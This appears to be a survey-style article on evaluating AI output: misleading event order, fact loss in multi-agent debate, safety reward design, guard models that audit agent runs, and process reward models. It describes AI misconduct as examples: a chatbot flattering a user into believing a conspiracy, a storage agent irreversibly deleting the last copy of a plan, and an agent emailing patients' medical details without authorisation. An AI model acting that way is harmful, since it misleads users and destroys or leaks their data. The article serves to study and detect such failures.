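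First Proof published its third batch, which tested five systems on ten new problems, on 14 October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a blank scored zero but an incorrect solution could score below zero, which penalized systems for making someone read a wrong proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic program that coordinates calls to commercial models, solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank, so it solved three of the five it attempted.

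Six of ProofCouncil's nine submissions had passed in June. The improvement is hard to measure because the problems and the scoring rules changed, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining the two batches into one success rate.

Leaving a problem blank can be better than submitting a polished wrong proof. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested late-2025 models on 253 problems from a textbook on randomised algorithms. GPT-5-Thinking produced 120 correct proofs and 113 incorrect ones, while Grok-4 produced 84 correct and 36 incorrect. The study counts the remaining attempts, 20 for GPT-5-Thinking and 133 for Grok-4, separately as failed. GPT-5-Thinking solved more problems but also produced about three times as many wrong proofs for readers to find.

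Referees carefully check only a small part of what models now write. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers that claim to solve at least 372 long-standing problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that only 127 of the solutions come with code that lets a computer check their logic. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts, all without such code.

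### True statements that tell a false story

The philosopher Paul Grice used the word implicature for what a speaker suggests without stating it. Listeners infer implicatures by assuming that the speaker is truthful, relevant and orderly, and gives as much information as the situation needs. "She took the pill and fell ill" suggests that the pill came first and probably caused the illness, but states neither.

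Checking an account one statement at a time tests only whether each statement is true. The statements may still be in the wrong order or irrelevant to the question. The account may also leave out something essential or imply a cause that was not there. The chatbot's reply about the price of a coat was true, but its implication misled customers.

FactScore, a widely used method from 2023, splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of these facts that a source supports, regardless of the order in which the text presents them. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test that exploits this gap. In its example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the story opens with the outing, Amy seems to have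 provoked the violence.

They made each lie from a correct summary of a television episode or a literary text:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, split the summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list by a chosen amount.
3. GPT-4o mini wrote a new text from the shuffled list, one event at a time. At each step, the prompt told it that the next event happened after everything so far and should follow naturally. When the researchers supplied the whole list at once, the model often failed to keep the false order.

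The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs whose order is reversed. Amy's story has three events and so three pairs. Moving the outing to the front reverses two of them, so the shuffle is 2/3. A lie is harder to catch when its order is nearly correct, so the four lies made from each correct summary range from easy, with 80–90% of pairs reversed, to extremely hard, with only 5–15%.

The finished set has 1,303 items, with source texts averaging about 4,200 words. Human annotators read a sample of 200 lies. They judged that at least 96% changed the meaning of the original, at least 98% kept its events intact and at least 94% read smoothly at every level of difficulty.

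The researchers used AUC-ROC to measure how well each method separated true summaries from lies. AUC-ROC is the probability, given here in percent, that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 50. In the table below, AlignScore checks whole sentences instead of atomic facts, and DoveScore is the researchers' own method.

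| Method | What it checks | Average | Hardest lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | Atomic facts, one at a time | 50.45 | 49.65 |
| AlignScore | Sentences, one at a time | 56.63 | 56.30 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | The whole text | 64.23 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore | Atomic facts and the order of events | 65.25 | 57.87 |

FactScore did no better than chance. It ran on GPT-4o mini, which scored 64.23 when it judged whole texts, so the loss of almost 14 points comes from the method. A stronger model would not necessarily help. If every atomic fact in the lie is true, even a perfect fact-checker gives the lie and the true summary the same full score, for an AUC-ROC of 50. FactScore could do better only if some of the atomic facts kept words such as "after" that state the false order.

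This limit does not apply to judges that read the whole text. The best of them scored 64.23, but it was a small model from July 2024, and the open models in the test had at most 70 billion parameters. Frontier models of 2026 may well do much better.

DoveScore keeps the separate facts but adds a check on their order. It divides them into events, such as a resignation, and descriptions that hold at any time, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. The score is

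DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the proportion of the facts that are events, S_E is the share of events that the source supports, and S_D is the same share for descriptions. S_EO is one minus the shuffle between the order of the supported events in the source and their order in the text. In the false version of Amy's story, all three facts are true events, so its FactScore is 1, but the shuffle of 2/3 reduces its DoveScore to 1/3.

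DoveScore beats FactScore by 14.8 points, but it beats asking GPT-4o mini about the whole text by only one point, and does slightly worse than that on the hardest lies. This may be because its formula counts all reversed pairs equally, while a reader may care about only one of them. A story with ten events has 45 pairs, so if the writer swaps two neighbouring events, the order score falls only to 44/45, or about 0.98, even if the swap turns an effect into a cause.

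To check an implied cause directly, a fact-checker would first have to write it as a claim, such as "Amy's outing led to Mike's violence". In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works related to formal methods for fact-checking and found none that formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form.

### Facts that mislead when others are missing

Checking the order cannot reveal an omission either. FactScore and DoveScore grade only what the text contains, so a summary that leaves out the decisive event can still get full marks. Suppose a report says a drug halved deaths in a trial of only twelve patients. A summary that leaves out the number of patients is still true, but it makes the evidence sound far stronger than it is.

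In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in discussions between language models. They took 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 issues from news articles, and split the background of each into atomic facts. GPT-5 marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. The researchers gave each agent some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no position. The agents, which ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5, then discussed the issue for three rounds, while a model recorded which facts still appeared in their messages.

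After three rounds, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's messages, depending on the model, the kind of issue and who could read whose messages. Discussion caused much of the loss. On the news issues, agents running on GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they all talked to each other, but only 19.2% over three rounds without interaction. The facts that remained tended to be more general than those that disappeared.

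The researchers then asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts, meaning those that at least one agent still mentioned, would support a misleading picture of the original issue. The share of misleading pictures rose from 31.0% after the first round to 64.5% after the third for the moral disputes, and from 33.9% to 58.4% for the news. When they kept only the facts that all agents still mentioned, the share was about 90% or higher in every round. Few facts meet that condition, and a very short list can mislead just by leaving out so much.

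These rates depend heavily on GPT-5, which chose the critical facts and judged the results. Human annotators agreed with its choice of critical facts about 77% of the time. Any summary loses some information, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a threshold for when that loss becomes harmful.

The researchers tested whether discussion changes verdicts, using moral cases on which people largely agreed and which a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a discussion between agents, the verdict was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. Missing facts are one likely cause. Pressure to agree could be another, because in the main experiment the agents' positions moved closer together as the facts disappeared.

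## Harmful answers and actions built from helpful or harmless parts

A true, complete and well-organised answer can still do harm because of what someone will use it for. An agent can also do harm through a series of ordinary actions. In both cases, a checker that looks for false or invalid steps may flag nothing.

### Helpful steps towards a harmful goal

If someone asks a language model how to do something dangerous, a grader who scores each step for accuracy, clarity and detail will give the highest marks to the instructions most likely to work. These criteria suit instructions for repairing a bicycle, but here they reward harmful answers.

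If a plan needs all n of its steps to work, and each works with independent probability p, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step plan therefore succeeds about 12% of the time when p is 0.9, and about 82% of the time if better instructions raise p to 0.99. Mistakes that would ruin a proof would also ruin a dangerous plan, so removing them makes both more likely to succeed.

Also scoring each step for harm only partly solves the problem. Many of the steps in a harmful plan, such as measuring a quantity or hiring a van, also occur in harmless plans. A grader who sees one of these steps but not the goal has no reason to object to it.

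### Adding scores and setting limits

A simple way to combine the two aims is to add up the helpfulness of the steps and subtract a penalty for harm:

score = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ − λH

Here hᵢ is the helpfulness of step i, H is the harm done by the whole answer, and λ is the weight given to harm. Suppose each useful detail earns one point, the penalty λH is 10 points, and a refusal scores zero. A harmful answer with eight details scores −2, which is lower than the refusal, but one with 15 details scores 5, which is higher.

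With a larger λ, an answer needs more detail to outweigh the penalty, but the model also refuses more low-risk questions, including many medical ones. Averaging the step scores, one of several other aggregation rules, would stop length alone from outweighing the penalty.

The alternative is to maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. If the limit is 2 and an answer's harm is 10, the answer is out, however many details it contains. Dai, Pan and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained one model to predict helpfulness, R, and another to predict harm, C, from separate human judgements. They then trained the policy to maximise average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit d, using the expression

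average R − λ × (average C − d)

This looks like the first formula, but λ now changes during training. It rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. A weakness is that the limit applies to an average. If 95 answers have a harm of 0 and five have a harm of 10, the average is 0.5, which may satisfy the limit even though five answers are dangerous.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-5, which it described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier safety training taught models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to want. This works badly for questions that a student and a would-be attacker might ask in the same words. Safe-completions training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model should help as much as the safety policy allows, for example by explaining a subject in general terms while leaving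 out the dangerous details. OpenAI reported that this method made its models safer and more helpful than refusal training did.

A simple reward that can favour such an answer multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and a safe general explanation 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Adding detail cannot raise the dangerous answer's score, because its safety score is zero. The general explanation scores higher than the refusal, so the model is still rewarded for being useful. This works only if the grader recognises danger in the answer as a whole.

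### When every reply is supportive

Even judging whole answers can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot sympathises, then helps him list the incidents that worried him. Later it agrees that the list shows a pattern and helps him write a letter accusing them. Each reply is kind and responds to what he has just said. By the end, he is more certain of the plot and about to act on it, although he has learned nothing new about his colleagues.

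The danger comes from treating the chatbot's agreement as evidence. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the plot is real, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if it is. Each agreement then doubles the odds, and after five of them he puts the probability at about 63%. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the plot was real, its replies were not evidence and he should still be at 5%.

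A grader who scores each reply for warmth and relevance could rate them all highly. To notice the problem, the grader would have to compare the start of the conversation with the end and check whether new evidence justified the change in belief. The chatbot may also defend its earlier agreement, much as the models that Zhang and colleagues tested defended their first answers.

### Deleting the last copy

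An agent can produce the same pattern with actions. Suppose an office asks an assistant to free up storage space. Its rules allow it to archive duplicates, delete a file if another copy exists, and clear archived files more than seven years old. One file is a building plan from 2015 that the office still uses.

| Step | Action | Why the rules allow it | Copies of the plan left |
|---|---|---|---|
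| 1 | Search for duplicates and find two copies of the plan | Searching changes nothing | 2 |
| 2 | Move one copy to the archive | The plan is a duplicate | 2 |
| 3 | Delete the other copy | The archive holds a copy | 1 |
| 4 | Clear archived files more than seven years old | The retention rule allows it | 0 |

The assistant followed every rule but still destroyed the plan. Step 3 was safe only as long as the archived copy survived, and step 4 deleted that copy. If the assistant had skipped either deletion, the office would still have the plan. Clearing the archive before moving anything into it would also have saved the plan, at least until the next clear-out.

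The rules cover individual actions, but the office needs the result to still include at least one copy of every file in use. A checker can test for this only if it tracks the copies from one step to the next.

### Three definitions of an unsafe run

Several works from 2026 test whether models can recognise unsafe agent runs, and they define "unsafe" differently. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a family of guard models, which are models that check the behaviour of other systems. Many earlier guard models looked only at the final message, so they could miss a dangerous action followed by a polite summary. AgentDoG models read the whole trajectory. Each step tᵢ consists of an action and the observation that follows it, and the definition is

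trajectory is unsafe ⇔ at least one step tᵢ is unsafe

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) also label each trajectory safe or unsafe in *HINTBench*, but they mark every risky step and its type as well. In their runs, the user's instructions are benign, the tools are valid and nobody is trying to mislead the agent, so the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes. They count only mistakes with serious or irreversible consequences. For example, an agent rescheduling a meeting might send private notes to the wrong person because it didn't check the recipient. The types of risky step cover actions the user did not authorise, actions the system cannot support, unfounded factual claims, skipped checks and confusion about what has already happened.

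*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives one verdict for each whole run and does not label individual steps. For each unsafe run, it also labels the main source of the risk, the main way the agent failed and the main harm that followed. Some runs have delayed triggers, where a risk enters early and takes effect several turns later. The benchmark also includes safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so that a model cannot rely on the topic alone to tell them apart.

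The storage example shows that the "at least one unsafe step" rule is ambiguous. If a checker judges each step only by whether that step is permitted on its own, all four steps pass and the rule gives the wrong verdict. If the checker may consider earlier steps, it can call step 4 unsafe because that step deletes the last copy. The rule then gives the right verdict, but only because the checker used the history to judge step 4.

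*AgentDoG* seems to use the broader reading. Its list of failures includes unsafe sequences of actions, failure to foresee consequences, and changes to files without a backup. Its models also receive the full trajectory, so a good model could flag the storage run.

Even then, marking step 4 shows where the loss became final, which may not be where the assistant should have acted differently. The assistant could have left the plan out of the archive at step 2, kept the working copy at step 3 or checked for other copies at step 4. Wang and colleagues allow several marks, and their category of skipped checks includes the missing check before an irreversible deletion. Li and colleagues would need only the verdict that the run was unsafe, but the office could not tell from that verdict which step to change.

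The rule can also be too strict. If an agent deletes the wrong file but restores it from the bin a moment later, the run still contains an unsafe step, so it would get the same label as a run that ends with the plan destroyed.

### Recognising danger and finding its source

The usual measure in these tests is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe runs that the model flags. Wang and colleagues instead average the F1 for safe runs and the F1 for unsafe runs. Because of this difference, the scores below, all out of 100, cannot be used to rank the tests by difficulty.

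| | *AgentDoG* | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in the test | 500, from an earlier release of ATBench | 596 | 1,000 |
| Average length | 9.0 turns | 24.0 steps | 9.0 turns |
| Best F1 for judging the run | 93.0 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Harder task | Name the source of the risk | Find the risky steps and name their exact type | Name the source of the risk |
| Best score on the harder task | 82.0 (accuracy) | 37.9 (F1) | 46.8 (accuracy) |

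Only Wang and colleagues measure how well models find the risky step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 for judging whole runs, 80.3. Its best F1 for finding the risky steps was 60.7, even though an answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the risky one. In a 24-step run, that margin covers up to seven steps, so a random guess would match a given risky step up to 29% of the time. When the models also had to name the exact type of failure, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best F1, 37.9.

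People did much better than the models. Three evaluators who had studied the guidelines but not the answers averaged 91.0 for judging runs, 89.6 for finding the risky steps, and 73.2 for finding them and naming their exact type. People found the risky steps almost as well as they judged runs, whereas models were much worse at finding the steps. Letting the models reason at greater length did not consistently help.

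These figures come from the 536 synthetic runs in the set. The researchers kept only runs that all three annotators accepted, which makes the labels more reliable but probably leaves out the borderline cases that a real auditor would find hardest. The other 60 runs, which are reconstructions of patterns from audits of office agents, are too few for a stable ranking.

Models were also worse at detecting danger before the consequences appeared. Wang and colleagues cut off unsafe runs just after the first risky action and mixed them with partial safe runs. The best F1 fell to 64.4, and the models tended to label unsafe runs as safe. In the storage assistant example, a warning after step 4 would come too late to save the plan.

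Li and colleagues found that models were better at noticing that a run is unsafe than at explaining why. GPT-5.4 had the best F1, 76.7, for judging whether runs were safe, but calling every run unsafe would score about 66 because almost half of the runs are unsafe. GPT-5.4 named the right source of risk in only 33.6% of unsafe runs and the right kind of failure in 13.5%. An AgentDoG model did better, at 46.8% and 16.5%. Some of the difficulty comes from the categories, since human annotators agreed on the kind of failure only 67.3% of the time.

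The AgentDoG results also show how much these scores depend on the test. The same small model reached an F1 of 93.0 on the earlier release of ATBench but only 71.1 on the larger, newer one, which has longer runs and delayed triggers. The earlier release used different tools from the model's training data but came from the same generation process. On the synthetic runs in the test by Wang and colleagues, another AgentDoG model was correct 73.3% of the time, slightly less than the 74.6% it would have scored by calling every run unsafe.

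### Bringing distant steps together

A checker can judge a combination of steps more easily if it sees the steps side by side. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate phones. One pass takes each screen and action separately and briefly describes the likely consequence. Another reads all the descriptions and judges the run.

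This shortens the record, but the first pass has to select what to record from each step without seeing the later ones. In the storage example, the second pass could connect step 2 with step 4 only if the description of step 2 mentioned the building plan. The final prompt also checks for a clear risk in any single step, so the method may still miss a run in which only the combination of steps is risky. On 102 safe and 102 unsafe phone runs, the safety version of the method reached an F1 of 69.7, compared with 66.7 for labeling every run unsafe.

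Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, designed a method for cases where the evidence is thinly spread, appears long before the harm or becomes alarming only in combination. In one of their examples, a long text consists mostly of ordinary medical advice, and only a few late passages reveal that someone wants to fake a fever. The method works in two stages:

1. A language model called the Compressor reads the whole trajectory, followed by 16 special tokens. The model can use each token to draw information from any part of the trajectory. The result is S, a set of 16 lists of numbers.
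2. Another language model, the Reader, takes the original trajectory with S attached and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe.

The Reader still has the full trajectory because compression can lose details, and S works as a guide to what matters. The training data contain only one safe or unsafe label per run, so nobody has to mark the risky steps. Training adjusts only the 16 tokens, a small set of weights added to the Compressor, and the final layer that turns the Reader's output into a probability.

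The main competing method in the experiments was MAGE, which keeps a written memory and updates it during the run. When the storage assistant archives the plan, a system like MAGE has to either record or skip that step before the assistant clears the archive. The Compressor reads both steps before selecting what to keep.

Hong and colleagues report that TRACE improved accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points over strong alternatives on three agent-safety tests. The gain varied widely. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, TRACE scored 91.6% on ASSEBench compared with 83.1% for MAGE, but on R-Judge, which has shorter runs, it scored 93.4% compared with 92.6%. TRACE had the highest accuracy with all four base models in the main experiments, but in additional runs with two Qwen2.5 models, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model beat it on R-Judge by 7 and 10 points.

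TRACE's advantage was largest on longer texts. As the context grew to more than 8,000 words in the LongSafety test, the share of safe results fell from about 79% to 76% for TRACE and from about 78% to 55% for MAGE. But the test put the most relevant paragraphs first and added less relevant ones after them. It therefore shows that TRACE handles less relevant text well, but not that it can connect two clues that are far apart.

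When the researchers removed S, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%. The Reader relies on S, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit of compression because removing S also removes nearly all the trainable parts of the system. An ordinary fine-tuned model without compression scored 92.4%.

TRACE also missed some harmful combinations of ordinary steps. In one run, an agent searched a clinical system for patients with Huntington's disease, looked up a doctor and emailed the doctor the list. TRACE labeled the run safe, although the agent never checked whether it was allowed to send the patients' details. TRACE also wrongly flagged an agent that had followed a homeowner's request to set the home alarm to switch off when the owner's phone joined the Wi-Fi.

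Both mistakes concern authorisation, which a checker cannot judge just by connecting the steps. It also needs information about who may receive medical records and the fact that an alarm's owner may switch it off. When TRACE flags a run correctly, it gives an auditor a probability and a set of numbers that people cannot interpret, so the auditor needs a separate method to find the step to change.

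## How a single step gets its score

A checker has to score each step separately to identify which one to change. Researchers use "step score" for three different quantities, and a step can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three quantities under one name

A step score can measure whether the step itself is correct, or whether the whole prefix, up to and including that step, is free of errors. It can also be a success estimate, which is the estimated probability that the prefix will lead to a correct final answer.

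The table shows all three applied to the wrong price solution. The values in the last column are invented, as if a model had written eight completions from each prefix.

| Step | Is the step correct? | Is the prefix free of error? | Completions that reach 96 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The price rises to 120 dollars | Yes | Yes | 7 of 8 |
| 2. An equal cut undoes the rise | No | No | 5 of 8 |
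| 3. So the price returns to 100 dollars | Disputed | No | 2 of 8 |
| 4. Check: 100 × (1 + 0.20 − 0.20) = 100 | Disputed | No | 0 of 8 |

After the first error, graders disagree about whether a later step is correct, but the prefix is incorrect either way because it contains that error. The success estimate can rise again if a later step repairs the mistake. The estimate also depends on which model writes the completions. A stronger model would repair the error in step 2 more often, so the same false sentence would get a higher score.

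*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) notes that some papers define a PRM as a model that scores whether a step is correct, and others as one that predicts eventual success. *Hard2Verify* criticises the second definition because a step that could still lead to the right answer need not be correct. Which definition a scorer follows depends mostly on where its training labels come from.

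### Labels from people

The neutral label in PRM800K let Lightman and colleagues postpone a decision about doubtful steps. Their labellers usually stopped at the first error, so the labels mainly record where that error is.

Stopping there avoids an awkward question. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, argue that later steps inherit the first error, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined. They label prefixes instead. If y is 1 for a prefix that contains an error and 0 for one that does not, then

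y(prefix up to step t + 1) ≥ y(prefix up to step t)

A longer prefix still contains every error of the shorter one, so the label can change from 0 to 1 but never back. Jia and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K for comparison and marked every step from the first error onwards as incorrect. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same human judgements but trained their scorer only on the steps up to and including the first error, which left out steps 3 and 4.

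Under prefix labels, a model gets no credit for correcting itself, which reasoning models often do. Jia and colleagues suggest removing whatever the model has retracted and scoring the remaining argument, which they represent as a graph with arrows from premises to conclusions. If a later step withdrew the claim about equal cuts and everything based on it, the remaining graph would be free of error again. They report no test of this extension.

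Human labelling is also slow. The 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of work to label, or about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. At that rate, labelling as many steps as PRM800K contains would take more than 200,000 hours.

### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, replaces the human reader with rollouts. A model samples k completions from a prefix, and a program counts how many reach the known right answer:

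success estimate = completions with the right answer / k

In the price example, the model continues from step 2, the false claim that an equal cut undoes the rise. Five of its eight completions fix the mistake, so the step scores 5/8, or 0.625. Researchers often convert this fraction into a hard label, which counts a step as correct if at least one completion succeeds. Under that rule, step 2 counts as correct.

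Rollouts can also mislabel a correct step. Suppose a prefix contains no error, but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 5% of the time. If all eight completions fail, the step gets a label of 0, and the probability of this is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. With 128 completions, the probability that all fail is about 0.1%. For this reason, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, sampled 128 completions per step on the hardest problems and 32 on the easiest.

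Extra completions do not help with the false step in the price solution. They only measure more precisely how often the model repairs it.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, examined this noise. According to Zhao and colleagues, it found that many steps with a success estimate above zero are incorrect, and that scorers learn better from hard labels than from the fractions. To reduce the noise, the team had another language model judge the steps as well, and kept only the solutions on which both methods agreed. In the price example, a competent judge would reject step 2, and the solution would be dropped from the training data.

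Researchers often use ProcessBench, a collection of about 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, to compare scorers trained on different labels. The problems range from grade school (GSM8K) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). People marked the first error in each solution, or recorded that there was none. A scorer has to identify the exact step where the first error occurs. Its F1 on this test is the harmonic mean of the percentage of wrong solutions in which it finds the first error and the percentage of correct solutions that it passes. This differs from the F1 used in the agent-safety tests.

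Zhao and colleagues list three scorers built on Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. The F1 scores are 28.9 for the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K, and 73.5 for the one trained on the Qwen team's filtered labels. The training sets also differ in size and content, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But the Math-Shepherd scorer fails in the way we would expect from its labels. On Omni-MATH, it passed 95.0% of the correct solutions and found the first error in only 4.0% of the wrong ones, according to figures that Jia and colleagues reproduce.

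Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by comparing each success estimate with the one before it:

progress at step t = success estimate after step t / success estimate before step t

They label the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the price example, the estimate falls from 7/8 to 5/8 at step 2, a ratio of 0.71, so the step now counts as wrong. If only six of the eight completions had succeeded after step 1, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the false step would have passed. The rule improved their scorer's ProcessBench result modestly, from 73.2 with ordinary hard labels to 75.2. With a threshold of 1.0, which means a correct step can never lower the estimate, the scorer reached only 72.3.

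### Labels from final answers alone

Rollouts require dozens of extra completions for every step. Using the solution's own final answer takes less computation, because a program only has to check it once. But when that answer is wrong, it is hard to tell which steps caused the error. If a scorer adds up or averages its step scores and learns to match the outcome, training pushes the scores of all steps in a failed solution in the same direction. It penalizes the correct rise to 120 dollars as much as the false claim about equal cuts.

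Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. A solution is wrong if any of its prefixes contains an error, and correct otherwise. Their method, Learnable Credit Assignment, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the whole solution once. At the end of each step t, it outputs pₜ, the probability that the prefix up to that point contains an error. A high score is therefore bad.
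2. A formula pools p₁ to p_T, the scores for all T steps, into one probability that the whole solution is wrong.
3. Training compares this probability with the checked final answer and adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch.

This is a case of multiple instance learning, in which a system is trained with labels only for groups of items and has to learn which items are responsible for each label. Researchers use the same approach to find a small anomaly in a large medical image when they know only that the image contains one.

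For the second stage, Jia and colleagues tried using the largest pₜ as the probability that the solution is wrong, assuming that a solution is wrong whenever any of its prefixes is wrong. The scorer soon collapsed into an outcome reward model. On 1,024 wrong solutions, its average error probability stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The last prefix is the whole solution, so the model could predict the outcome from that prefix alone, without using the earlier ones.

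Their replacement is a weighted sum:

P(solution is wrong) = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, with wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

Prefixes with a higher error probability get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The temperature α controls how unequal the weights are. As α approaches zero, the sum approaches the maximum, and as α grows, it approaches the plain average.

The price solution shows why the weighted sum discourages the collapse. A collapsed scorer would give the solution's four steps error probabilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1, while an accurate one would give 0, 1, 1 and 1. The maximum is 1 in both cases, so training on it would not favor the accurate scorer. With the weighted sum and α = 1, the collapsed scorer's prediction is 0.48 and the accurate scorer's is 0.89. Because the solution is wrong, the accurate scorer gets the smaller penalty.

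A scorer could do better still on this solution by flagging all four steps, which would raise its prediction to 1. But the correct solution to the price problem begins with the same first step, the rise to 120 dollars. Flagging that step there would raise the prediction for a correct solution from 0 to 0.58, and the added penalty would outweigh the gain. The method needs correct and wrong solutions to share steps in this way. Jia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough α, the true prefix labels minimise the expected penalty, provided that error-free prefixes do not occur too much more often in wrong solutions than in correct ones. Actual training may not reach that minimum.

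The scorers were trained on the 445,000 solutions in Math-Shepherd's data set, after its step labels were discarded. A scorer with 3 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 37.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.9 for the best competing method and 21.8 for Math-Shepherd's own labels. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 40.2, 38.1 and 27.8, in the same order. The larger scorer's lead came from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH it reached only 19.9, below two of its competitors, and found the first error in 11.3% of wrong solutions.

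Some of the remaining weakness may come from assuming that a right answer means every step was right. Under that assumption, the solution that worked out 12 face masks from "there are 2 days in a day" would count as free of error. In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues used human labels to sort solutions from PRM800K by whether they contained any error, then hid where the errors were. A newer model with 4 billion parameters, trained on this data, scored 64.3, close to one trained with the error locations. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the correct solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", the score fell only to 62.0. Since this mislabeling lowered the score so little, much of the jump from 40.2 may come from the newer model and different data.

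The temperature is a weak point of the method. The best value was 1 on Math-Shepherd's data, 0.2 on PRM800K and 0.03 on a set of questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. The researchers chose 1 by checking scores on one part of ProcessBench, so this choice still relied on some step labels.

### Scorers that write a critique

The scorers so far read a solution and output a number for each step. A generative scorer first writes out its reasons, as a human grader would. In *GenPRM*, the model writes an analysis of the step and a short program to test it. A computer runs the program, the model reads the output, and the score is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes":

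score of step t = P("Yes" | problem, steps so far, critiques and program outputs so far)

For step 2 of the price solution, the program might multiply 100 by 1.20 and 0.80. The output of 96 would show that the cut does not undo the rise, even if the written analysis had missed the error. The model can also write several critiques of the same step and average their scores.

Zhao and colleagues trained their scorers on only 23,000 examples. They took 7,500 problems, labelled the steps of sampled solutions with their progress rule, and used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to write the critiques. They then discarded every solution in which the judgments from the critique and the rollouts differed on any step, which removed about half of the solutions.

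The 7-billion-parameter scorer reached 75.2 on ProcessBench with one critique per step and 80.5 with eight. A scorer trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" directly reached 60.0. Most of the gain came from the written analysis, since a version without programs still reached 78.8 with eight critiques. ThinkPRM, another scorer from 2025, also writes out its reasoning before judging.

QwQ-32B, the model that wrote the training critiques, scores 83.7 on ProcessBench when researchers simply ask it to find the errors. It outperforms every scorer trained on its critiques, including one of the same size. Much of the specialised scorers' skill may therefore come from the general model, and their main advantage is that the small ones cost less to run.

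### A scorer trained without labels

In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues presented a method that uses neither step labels nor known answers. It relies on what a language model already implies about a solution through its next-token probabilities. To test whether the first error is at step j, a program inserts a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step j. It then reads off how probable the model finds each sign:

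score(j) = log P(−  after step j) + the sum of log P(+ after step t) over all t < j

A solution without errors gets a plus sign after every step. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95 after step 1 of the price solution, 0.4 after step 2, 0.5 after step 3 and 0.6 after step 4. The probability that step 2 is the first error is 0.95 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.57. For step 3 it is 0.95 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.19, and the probability that the solution has no errors is about 0.11, so the model's best guess is that the first error is in step 2.

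Scoring one solution at a time gives mediocre results, so the researchers put several marked solutions into the same text. The model can then use the earlier ones as examples when it judges the later ones. They trained a separate scorer to propose error positions that get a high joint score. They also had to correct the joint score because it could become very high whenever all the solutions were marked with the same error position, whether or not it was right.

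On the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest, the trained scorer reached 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8. The same base model, judging each solution separately, reached 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. The trained scorer's average of 48.4 is well above that of the final-answer method, although the trained scorer has twice as many parameters. It is still below the average of the scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels. Because the training signal comes entirely from the model's own judgements, the procedure can't correct an error the model makes consistently, such as treating equal percentage changes as cancelling out.

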